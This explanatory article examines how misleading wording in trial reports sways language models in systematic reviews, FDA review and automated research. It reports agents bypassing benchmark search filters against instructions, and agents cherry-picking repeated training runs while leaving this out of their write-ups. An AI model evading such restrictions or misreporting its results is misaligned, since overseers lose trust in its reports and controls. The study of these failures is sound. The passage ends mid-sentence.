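### A test that separates numbers from prose

To find out whether any of these remedies works, researchers need to vary the numbers and the prose separately. The spun and neutral abstracts in the experiment by Yun and colleagues differ in wording and sometimes in figures. Windisch and colleagues reversed the results and the conclusions together. A two-by-two design would cross them, with four versions of each trial report:

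- *Favourable numbers:* hazard ratio for death 0.75 (0.62 to 0.91), P = .003
- *Unfavourable numbers:* hazard ratio for death 0.98 (0.81 to 1.19), P = .84
- *Favourable prose:* "Treatment A is an effective new option for these patients."
- *Unfavourable prose:* "Treatment A offers these patients no advantage."

The two intervals are equally precise, so only the size of the effect changes. The methods, secondary outcomes, side effects and length stay the same, and the treatment names stay masked. The prose must not contain any numbers, because they would change the evidence as well as the wording.

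Let $S_{+-}$ be the mean benefit score for favourable numbers with unfavourable prose, and name the other three scores in the same way, with the numbers first. The effect of numbers is the average change in score when only the numbers improve, and the effect of prose is the average change when only the prose does:

$$N = \frac{(S_{++} - S_{-+}) + (S_{+-} - S_{--})}{2} \qquad P = \frac{(S_{++} - S_{+-}) + (S_{-+} - S_{--})}{2}$$

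The scores below are invented:

| Numbers | Prose | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For model X, the two effects are

$$N = \frac{(8.0 - 5.0) + (6.0 - 2.0)}{2} = 3.5 \qquad P = \frac{(8.0 - 6.0) + (5.0 - 2.0)}{2} = 2.5$$

For model Y, both are 0.5.

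An experiment that used only failed trials would compare the last two rows. The spin effect would be 3.0 for model X and 0.5 for model Y, so model Y would look much safer. That comparison would not show that model Y hardly distinguishes a drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter from one that does almost nothing. Model X does respond to the evidence, though prose sways it too easily.

An experiment that reverses the numbers and prose together would compare the first row with the last. That difference always equals $N + P$, which is 6.0 for model X. A model unaffected by the numbers, with a prose effect of 6.0, would get the same result.

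The ideal value of $P$ is zero, because the added sentence contains no evidence. $N$ has no single correct value, but experts could score the same four versions for comparison. A good remedy should bring $P$ close to zero without reducing $N$, but no one has tested whether the prompts that Yun and colleagues tried reduce $N$.

The test would need many different trials. If the effect of prose varied between trials with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 trials would measure the average effect to within about 0.3 points. Researchers could also ask the model whether each trial met its primary endpoint. Models already answer that question well when the numbers and prose agree, and the two crossed versions would show whether models follow the numbers or the prose when they conflict.

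## Consequences for AI-assisted systematic reviews

A systematic review should be a good defence against spin because its final estimate comes from the trials' combined numbers, which a phrase such as "at least as effective as" should never affect. When a language model does some of this work, the defence holds only if the model also works from the numbers.

### Where the trial authors' wording can enter

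| Stage | What should decide it | How wording can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Whether the patients, treatments and design fit the question | The abstract omits a disappointing outcome, so the trial looks irrelevant |
| Data extraction | The figures for the outcome the reviewers chose | The text steers the model towards a more favourable subgroup or endpoint |
| Risk-of-bias assessment | How the investigators ran the trial | Confident prose makes weak methods seem sound |
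| Pooling | The extracted figures alone | It cannot, unless the model compares conclusions instead of numbers |
| Conclusions | The pooled result and the quality of the evidence | The model adopts the trial authors' certainty |

Screening looks fairly safe. Cochrane has used machine learning to identify randomized trials since 2016, and whether a trial randomized its patients does not depend on its results. The main danger is that abstracts can leave out non-significant outcomes, as many did in the wound care trials that Chiu and colleagues described. A model that rejects every abstract that doesn't mention the reviewers' outcome would tend to discard trials where that outcome was non-significant.

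Risk-of-bias assessment asks whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result, for example because many patients dropped out. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* compared a model's judgements on 29 trials with those in Cochrane reviews. The judgements matched 73.1% of the time in one run and 75.9% in another. Nobody checked whether wording caused the mismatches, but it plausibly could have. Yun and colleagues tested 22 models and found that they rated spun abstracts as slightly more rigorous than neutral ones.

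Newer models can grade evidence much as experts do and still overlook specific errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer and found that the models' ratings of the strength of evidence were similar to the experts'. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught one of them, a miscalculated percentage, and the other models caught none. But GPT-5 found three errors that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two.

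### Extracting the numbers

Most published accuracy figures for data extraction come from models of 2024 and early 2025. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of background details without error and Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted 90.2%. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate than both, and its accuracy was lower on outcome data than on background details. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, OpenAI's o3 reached 75.3% across all fields, though on only five trials. A system built for public health reviews did worse in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, where 42% of its outputs were accurate and another 28% had only minor errors. Outcomes were among its weakest fields.

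Current models probably do better, but the newest test shows they can still fail in basic ways. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) ran six open models on 90 farming papers. With a direct prompt, Qwen3.6-27B produced no output for 42 of the papers, while the similar Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed this way on only 4. A reviewer would easily notice a missing paper, but if models fail more often on long or complicated reports, the remaining papers will not be a fair sample.

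Small error rates also add up. To pool a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a system like *AutoForest* (2026) extracts four numbers from each trial: the events and the total number of patients in each group. If a model copies each number correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets all four right in 81% of trials. A review of ten trials would then be free of errors only 13% of the time:

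$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

In practice, errors cluster in badly reported trials, so more reviews than this would be free of errors. Many errors would also be too small to matter.

Using two models helps catch errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports accuracy of about 80% for a single model and 94% where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed. Agreement is less reassuring when wording causes the error, because prose that emphasizes a subgroup could lead both models to the same wrong figure.

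A model may also check human work poorly. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers deliberately swapped two columns and then some rows in a table of correctly extracted data. The model approved all 40 misplaced entries and cited page numbers for them.

*AutoSynthesis* notes that statistics are hard to extract when they appear only in figures or appendices. A model that cannot read the figure may have to rely solely on the authors' sentence about it.

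### Counting votes instead of pooling

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested what models conclude when given the same studies that the reviewers used. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and a model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The researchers tested 25 models, providing the full text of studies where the licence allowed and abstracts otherwise.

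One question compares continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a statistically significant difference in survival to hospital discharge, and a model answered "no difference". But when the Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials, survival was higher with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.46).

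The model had counted votes. Vote counting treats each trial as a yes or a no, depending on whether its result was significant, and goes with the majority. It fails because several trials can each be too small to show an effect that is clear when they are combined. The interval gives the standard error of the pooled result, on the logarithmic scale:

$$SE_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\ln 1.46 - \ln 1.01}{3.92} \approx 0.094$$

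Suppose, for simplicity, that the three trials were equally precise and each observed a ratio of 1.21. The standard error of each would be larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$:

$$SE_{\text{each}} = 0.094 \times \sqrt{3} \approx 0.163 \qquad z_{\text{each}} = \frac{\ln 1.21}{0.163} \approx 1.17 \qquad z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\ln 1.21}{0.094} \approx 2.03$$

Each trial alone would have a p-value of about 0.24, but pooling all three would give a p-value of about 0.04. Counting the trials as three "no" votes would therefore miss a statistically significant pooled result.

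More trials make vote counting worse. If the true ratio is 1.21 and every trial has this precision, the chances of detecting the benefit are:

| Number of trials | Majority of votes | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 53% |
| 9 | 3% | 94% |

The reviewers' own answer deserves some caution, because an interval that starts at 1.01 only just excludes "no difference". "Uncertain effect" would also have been a defensible answer, but "no difference" was not, since the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 46% higher survival.

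Misleading wording can easily affect vote counting, because trial authors usually say whether their result was significant, and a model can count votes from those sentences without looking at an effect size. Pooling uses the numbers instead, so the model has to read them correctly. If it swapped the two groups in one of the three equal trials, the pooled ratio would fall from 1.21 to 1.07, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.28, and would no longer show a benefit.

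### How well the models matched the reviewers

DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62.4% of questions correctly (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. These percentages fit a total of 250 questions rather than 284 (62.4% is exactly 156 out of 250), so the scores may leave out part of the benchmark. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The models lost some marks because of formatting. In one case, DeepSeek V3 gave the right answer in bold, and it was marked wrong because of the extra asterisks. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they read trials.

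Polzak and colleagues conclude that even the best models lag behind clinicians, but their evidence is weak. Three clinicians answered 20 questions each and averaged 72%. With only 60 answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 60% to 83%, which includes DeepSeek V3's score. The paper's comparison uses the highest-scoring clinician, who answered 15 of 20 correctly.

"Uncertain effect" was the hardest answer for the models. They rarely chose it and often answered "no difference" instead, mistaking a lack of proof for proof of equality, a confusion that also appeared in the tests with p-values. The benchmark's answers contain some of the same confusion, because annotators marked "no difference" as correct when reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference". Two reviews with equally wide intervals could therefore have different correct answers, depending on whether the reviewers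 wrote "no significant difference" or "we are uncertain".

Other mistakes were clearer. One question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients with a fungal infection. Of the two studies, one found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received.

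In another case, DeepSeek V3 seems to have repeated a trial report's interpretation of its own results. The trial tested methylphenidate against placebo for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the methylphenidate group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference, and none of the models got this right.

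A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. Suppose fatigue falls by 5 points on the drug and by 3 on placebo, each with a standard error of 2. The p-values are 0.01 and 0.13, but the difference between the groups is only 2 points:

$$z = \frac{5 - 3}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.71 \qquad p \approx 0.48$$

The abstract included no figures for the placebo group, so a model that had only the abstract could have detected that the comparison was missing but could not have made it.

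Polzak and colleagues suggest that models may be too easily swayed by the style of scientific papers. In their example, DeepSeek R1 concluded from a 12-patient trial that doxepin reduced fatigue, while the reviewers considered the data insufficient. However, the trial also reported p = 0.02, so a model that ignored the prose and relied on the 0.05 threshold would have made the same mistake. MedEvidence does not record which studies contain spin, so it cannot show whether a model was swayed by the prose or relied on the threshold.

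Instructions to be more critical did not reliably help. When the prompt asked models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence, the five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points from reading full articles where they were available, while some weaker models did better with abstracts alone. Access to the studies clearly mattered, since DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4% when it had to answer from memory. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) also found that relevant context improved answers to questions from systematic reviews.

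### Do models fail when the studies disagree?

DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, and 41.21% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle with conflicting studies and are not sceptical enough.

The contrast partly results from the method, because DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies agreed with the review. The researchers gave it one study at a time and asked it the review's question. If its answer matched the review's, they counted the study as agreeing. The 92.45% therefore comes from questions that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly from each study alone, and the 41.21% from questions that it had answered wrongly from each study alone. For a question with only one study, the label and the score come from almost the same test.

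To check DeepSeek V3's labels, two clinicians each judged 50 questions from a single study, and on average they agreed with the labels 74% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the labels are usable but noisy. The pattern also appeared in models that had not produced the labels, though they may share DeepSeek V3's weaknesses.

The lower figure may be more informative. When DeepSeek V3 failed on every study separately, it still reached the reviewers' answer about two times in five when given all the studies together. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but others could reflect real synthesis. Human labels would give a fairer test, especially if they also recorded whether the studies disagreed in their numbers or only in their conclusions.

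### Agents that search for the evidence themselves

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested models that have to find the studies as well as interpret them. Their benchmark, SciConBench, turns the objective of each Cochrane review into a question. It adds new reviews every month and had 9,214 questions by October 2026. The model searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion, and a set of automated steps breaks this paragraph and the Cochrane authors' conclusion into single facts. The overall score is again F1, but precision includes a penalty for contradictions:

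$$\text{precision} = s\,(1 - c)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the model's facts that the Cochrane review supports, and $c$ is the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the Cochrane authors' facts that the model's paragraph covers.

A model could score well by finding the Cochrane review online. In Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the lead researcher describes agents looking for the reviews even when the prompt told them not to. The search tools therefore remove anything published after the review, results from Cochrane's websites, and results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles. They also block web pages whose text mentions either. DeepSeek V4 Pro still bypassed these filters once by requesting a review from a database with an identifier it had memorised, and the researchers then blocked that method.

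Blocking lowered every system's score. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of the original group, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. The filter also removes some legitimate evidence, since many papers mention Cochrane's methods, but a manual check of 150 search and browsing results suggested this was uncommon. The blocked score better indicates how a model would handle a question that no review has answered.

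The latest results, from September 2026, cover 185 recent reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the largest share of the reviewers' facts (0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264), for an overall score of 0.312. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead is large, but its score is only roughly comparable with the earlier best of 0.337 because the questions were different.

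Precision falls when a model states something true that the Cochrane review does not mention, as well as when it states something false, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that most of what the model wrote was false. With blocking on, GPT-5.1 averaged about 53 facts per answer, while the Cochrane authors' conclusions averaged about 10. The reviews contradicted only 4.5% of GPT-5.1's facts and neither supported nor contradicted 65.8%. The Cochrane authors' conclusions scored 0.95, which is the score a model would get by copying them. A second team of experts, writing independently from the same trials, would probably score lower.

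The share of answers with at least one contradiction can also mislead, because longer answers have more chances to contain a mistake. That share was 80.6% for GPT-5.1 and 44.8% for DR Tulu, a small open model. But DR Tulu wrote only about 16 facts per answer, and the reviews contradicted 5.3% of them, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.1's.

The types of mistake are more worrying than the overall scores. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of models at work and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of search or source selection in 6. Some models claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", even when they had retrieved the Cochrane review that contradicted the claim. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. In a separate sample, Gemini 3 Pro claimed there was "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but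 the Cochrane authors rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low.

Jung and colleagues list an answer from o3-deep-research as an example of a wrong direction of effect. The model wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement from early surgery for bleeding in the brain, but the Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery may reduce deaths and improve recovery. The model did not claim that surgery was harmful. Its answer looks more like the resuscitation error, treating non-significant results as evidence against a benefit that appears when the trials are pooled. Nearly all the systems also did worse on reviews of treatments than on other reviews, which is consistent with difficulty combining effect estimates. We can't tell from the benchmark how often the wording of the trial reports caused the errors.

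### What review organizations require

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all set standards for reviews, endorsed the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) makes review authors responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. It calls for human oversight and for authors to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Cochrane adds that authors must ensure AI does not compromise the rigour of their methods.

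Cochrane issued further guidance in March 2026. The guidance sorts uses of AI into acceptable, needing human verification, and inappropriate, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*. Cochrane is also studying two commercial tools chosen from 48 submissions, but it does not endorse them. Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, June 2026* (2026) points authors to advice on when not to use AI.

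Human verification is the requirement most likely to catch an error caused by wording, but its success depends largely on what the person checks. If a model repeats a claim from a spun abstract, its answer will match the abstract, so the checker needs to consult the results tables and the trial registry, preferably before seeing the model's answer. Expertise alone is not enough, because spin also raised the benefit scores that cancer specialists gave in the 2014 experiment.

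Disclosing how a review used AI lets readers know which judgements to recheck, though it doesn't catch errors by itself. "The model extracted event counts, and two people checked them against the tables" is much more useful for this than "we used AI to assist with the review".

Ordinary statistical rules may do more to prevent vote counting than any rule about AI. From July 2026, Cochrane requires new submissions to use updated random-effects methods, which pool trials while allowing the true effect to vary between them. These methods require an effect estimate and its precision for each trial, and a model's statement that "most studies found no difference" provides neither. But following the rules would not reveal a wrong number, such as a subgroup result entered as the main one.

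The requirement to protect rigour could catch the widest range of errors if review teams test their tools on trial reports that contain spin. High average accuracy on clearly written trials would be weak evidence that a tool handles spin well. A team could run its tool on two copies of each trial report that differ only in their interpretive sentences. The extracted figures and risk-of-bias judgements should be the same for both copies, apart from the variation that appears when the tool reads the same copy twice.

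## Consequences for drug regulation

People who write systematic reviews usually have only what the investigators published. A drug regulator can demand much more, including the original analysis plan and often the data on each patient. Its reviewers therefore have a better chance of noticing when the prose doesn't match the numbers, though language models now do some of their reading.

### What a regulator reads

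A company that wants to sell a drug writes the application itself. For each main trial, the protocol and statistical analysis plan specify the primary endpoint, the method of analysis and any non-inferiority margin in advance. The company then turns the patient-level data into tables, figures and listings, describes these in study reports, and condenses the reports into summaries. Each step takes the reader further from the data and gives the company more room to interpret. An application often exceeds 500,000 pages, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Elsa* (2025), so a reviewer has good reason to start with the summaries.

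Two safeguards limit what favourable wording can achieve. Since the regulator has the plan, a company can't quietly choose a margin after seeing the results. Statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also rerun the main analysis from the patient-level data, and the word "comparable" in a summary doesn't affect their results. European regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses, so the second safeguard is weaker there.

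### Where the company's wording can still mislead

Both safeguards mainly protect the primary results of the main trials. FDA staff also use AI for literature reviews, where they have only the published articles and spin can enter as it does in any other review. According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), the FDA official Steven Musser warned at a conference in May 2026 that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without accounting for the quality of the studies. This mistake is similar to the vote counting that models did when they answered questions from Cochrane reviews.

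Long applications create another risk. A company may describe its drug as "comparable" in every summary, while the margin appears only in the plan and a methods section. If a reviewer asks how well the drug works, a search tool that retrieves the most relevant passages could return the company's conclusion several times and omit the margin. A misleading summary could also influence which analyses a busy reviewer reruns.

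Turow advises companies to run their applications through AI before filing, and reports that manufacturers are building tools to do this. Companies could use such tools to find and correct errors. They could also learn which phrases a model does not flag, though there is no evidence that any company has done so.

Re-analysis takes people, and the FDA has lost many. The US health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). The agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The staff shortage makes shortcuts more tempting, though it doesn't show that statisticians have stopped rerunning analyses.

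### What regulators do with language models

The FDA has described its own use of language models in a series of announcements:

| Date | Step | Uses named by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Completed a pilot with scientific reviewers | Repetitive review tasks |
| June 2025 | Gave all staff Elsa, a tool built on a language model | Summarising adverse events, comparing labels, speeding up protocol reviews, choosing inspection targets |
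| December 2025 | Added optional AI agents for multi-step tasks | Pre-market reviews, "review validation", safety surveillance, inspections |
| May 2026 | Released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, which combines more than 40 data sources and systems | Data analysis and charts, document drafting, custom agents, searching large collections |

The FDA's announcement of the pilot offers little evidence of quality. The agency quotes one official who said that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes, but it does not identify the tasks or give accuracy figures. BioSpace's *Amid Layoffs, Delays, FDA Turns to AI for Speedy Reviews* also noted the lack of detail at the time.

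By December 2025, more than 70% of FDA staff had used Elsa voluntarily, according to the agency's internal data. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports the US health secretary's April 2026 testimony that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals. Neither figure shows how many reviewers ask a model what a trial found, the use where slanted wording matters most.

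The FDA states that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of Elsa's output. As in systematic reviews, these checks will catch few errors if the experts compare the output only with the company's summary. Officials have also described REN Bench, an automated system for checking language models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets, but Turow's account gives no results and does not mention slanted text.

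Press reports are less favorable than the announcements. Fierce Biotech's *FDA adopts agentic artificial intelligence* mentions reports that Elsa gave inaccurate answers about the agency's leaders and approved products. Athni adds that some users found Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented research. These complaints concern early versions, and the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. They also describe fabrication and factual errors, which are different from accepting a company's overstatement.

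It is less clear what the FDA will do next. In May 2026 it expected Elsa to become the main way into its systems and data. By late July, the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, as Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a listed contact for the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI, said it was unclear who now governed the agency-wide work. (Anyone searching for newer documents should know that the FDA (2026) now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.)

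The FDA has also supported research on how well models read regulatory documents. In the FDA webcast *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), the Stanford researcher Russ Altman presented a benchmark that his team built with the agency's Office of Generic Drugs. Drug labels are a useful test of whether a model can find facts, but a poor test of whether a company's claims would mislead it, because the FDA has already reviewed the labels' wording.

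The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has its own AI initiative, called Regulus, according to Turow. Since 2024, European regulators have also had principles for their staff's use of language models. Under these principles, staff should think critically about a model's output and cross-check it.

### What the guidance covers

The two newest documents listed on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page are a draft guidance from January 2025 and a set of principles that the FDA and EMA issued together in January 2026. Neither requires anyone to test a model against misleading text.

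FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then judges the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans suitable tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

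In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the decision depends entirely on the model and a mistake could kill someone. In the other example, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. Mistakes could again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium.

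The FDA sensibly recommends that companies test a model on data that played no part in its development, report confidence intervals for its performance and, where a person works with the model, evaluate the two together. It also recommends explaining how well the test data match the conditions in which the model will work. A company whose model will read persuasive reports could take this as a reason to include such reports in its tests, but the FDA doesn't mention them.

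The draft also does not cover the use of AI to write an application, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It would clearly cover a model that changed a hazard ratio, but it might not cover one that described an inconclusive result as "comparable", because the result itself would be unchanged. A reviewer's summarizing tool could therefore be given wording from another model that nobody had to test in this way. Even a final version of the draft would contain only recommendations.

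The joint document, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), covers AI that companies use to generate or analyse evidence. Its ten short principles address documentation, data governance, clear communication and other matters. The eighth is the most relevant, and calls for using data and measures suited to the system's purpose to assess the whole system, including how people interact with the AI. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, notes that the principles are not formal guidance for industry, though they point to future guidance from both agencies.

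*Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that speakers at a December 2025 conference wanted the FDA to explain more specifically how it would regulate language models that companies use to develop or manufacture a product. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but it covers only medical devices.

The reasoning in the FDA's draft would also work for Elsa, although the FDA did not write the draft for its own reviewers. If a statistician reruns the main analysis, an Elsa summary has little influence on the decision, and the risk is moderate even though a wrong approval could do great harm. If nobody reruns the analysis and the reviewer relies on the summary, the risk is high. Staff shortages could therefore make Elsa riskier even if the software doesn't change.

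### Models for the labels, programs for the numbers

Trial tables can also contain numerical errors. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, cite corrections to documents for the FDA's cancer drug advisory committee as evidence that mistakes in arithmetic, denominators and subgroups can survive a company's checks. They built a system called PROVE to catch such mistakes. In PROVE, a language model interprets each row and column of a table, and ordinary programs then check whether the numbers are right.

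The language model is needed because companies label the same thing differently. One table might have a row called "Number of events" where another has "Patients who progressed or died". Once the model has identified what a row contains, a program can recalculate its percentages, or check that the number of patients with nausea doesn't exceed the number with any digestive side effect. It can also compare related tables. Each alert includes the expected value, the reported value and where the problem is, so a person can check it.

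Lu and colleagues simulated ten reporting packages for a lung cancer trial, from raw patient data to finished tables. They kept a clean copy of each package and planted 15 random errors in a second copy. When the labels matched the programs' vocabulary, the programs classified everything correctly in both copies, with or without a language model.

The researchers then reworded the labels and compared four ways of matching them. They also had seven biostatisticians each check one package without AI tools:

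| Method | Planted errors found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 53% | 99% |
| Similar spelling | 59% | 99% |
| Similar meaning, using text embeddings | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 100% |
| Biostatisticians | 47% | 53% |

When GPT-5.2 matched the labels, PROVE missed only one error, which was in the counts behind a survival curve. The other three versions ran the same numerical checks, so their misses came from failing to recognise labels. For example, they overlooked some p-values reported as exactly zero because they never ran the check on those cells. The experiment is good evidence that a model can understand varied labels and that its mistakes need not affect the arithmetic.

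The study by Lu and colleagues is weaker evidence that software checks trial reports better than people do. They planted only the kinds of errors that their programs were written to detect, while the biostatisticians had to work out for themselves what to look for. The biostatisticians had to spend at least 15 minutes on a review and could take up to an hour. They sometimes flagged a suspicious number next to the planted one, which counted as a false alarm. With more time, and on errors that nobody had anticipated, they might have done much better relative to the software.

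The data were also synthetic, and every package came from the same kind of cancer trial. Real packages have merged cells, unusual layouts and footnotes that change what a number means. None of the planted errors was a sentence that overstated the results in a correct table, so PROVE's results don't show whether it would catch spin. A company could easily add its own rule for comparing an interval with a margin, but the experiment did not test one.

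### One application, three readers

Suppose a company applies to sell a new stroke-prevention drug after a trial comparing it with the standard treatment. Under the trial's plan, the drug would count as non-inferior if the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (new drug over standard), calculated among all randomized patients, stayed below a margin of 1.25. The hazard ratio was 1.06 (0.88 to 1.28), P = .54. The interval extended above 1.25, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The company's summary still calls the drug "comparable to standard treatment (P = .54), with less bleeding".

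The study report also analyzes only those patients who took their treatment as instructed, with a hazard ratio of 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23). Including this analysis is proper, and many investigators report both, because patients who stop their treatment in a non-inferiority trial can make the two groups look more alike than they should. Here, however, the confidence interval from the second analysis falls just inside the margin.

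| Reader | What it works from | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing tool | The company's summary | Comparable, with less bleeding |
| Field-extraction tool, correct row | 1.06 (0.88 to 1.28), margin 1.25 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Field-extraction tool, wrong row | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23), margin 1.25 | Non-inferior |
| Human statistician | The plan and the patient-level data | Non-inferiority not shown, though narrowly |

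The summarizing tool is likely to repeat "comparable", as the 2024 models tended to do when they summarized spun abstracts. A newer model might well detect the problem if it also had the plan. With only the company's summary, even an excellent model could not compare the interval with the margin, because the summary contains neither. At best, the model could point out that P = .54 does not show that two drugs are equally good.

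A field-extraction tool would separate the figures from the company's wording, and code could then apply the non-inferiority rule. Its weak point is that it may take figures from the wrong row of a table, and recalculating the p-values would not catch that error. The extraction form therefore needs a field that records which patients each analysis included, and someone has to compare that field with the trial's analysis plan.

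The statistician would start from the plan, rerun the specified analysis and get 1.06. Rerunning it also makes it possible to test how much the answer depends on choices that the company might have preferred to make differently. For example, the upper limit of a 90% interval would be

$$SE = \frac{\ln 1.28 - \ln 0.88}{3.92} \approx 0.096 \qquad 1.06 \times e^{1.645 \times 0.096} \approx 1.24$$

which is inside the margin. Some trials legitimately use a 90% interval, so a reader without the plan could easily accept one here. The statistician knows that the company had agreed to 95%.

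The regulator might still approve the drug after a narrow failure, for patients at high risk of bleeding. With a flat prior, there is about a 73% chance that the new drug prevents strokes less well than the old one, but only about a 4% chance that it is worse by more than the margin. The regulator would have to weigh less bleeding against a probable small loss of protection from strokes, and a reviewer who had read only "comparable" would not know about that loss.

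## Consequences for the oversight of automated research

A growing share of research reports come from AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and describe the results in a paper. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, including for running experiments. Other models increasingly review, grade or summarize what the agents write.

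An overseer of automated research who relies on the agent's write-up instead of the results will believe whatever the agent overstated, and may then adopt a useless method or drop a good one. Unlike most readers of a medical abstract, the overseer can usually open the files behind the report.

### What agents claim about their own experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

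Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both overstated their results in their write-ups. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up.

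A useless method can appear to gain a lot this way. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 runs will then be about 1.54 points above the true average. *Beyond fabrication* adds that the agents picked the best result separately for each dataset, which inflates the score more than picking one run would. With four datasets and independent noise, the single run with the best average would be too high by only

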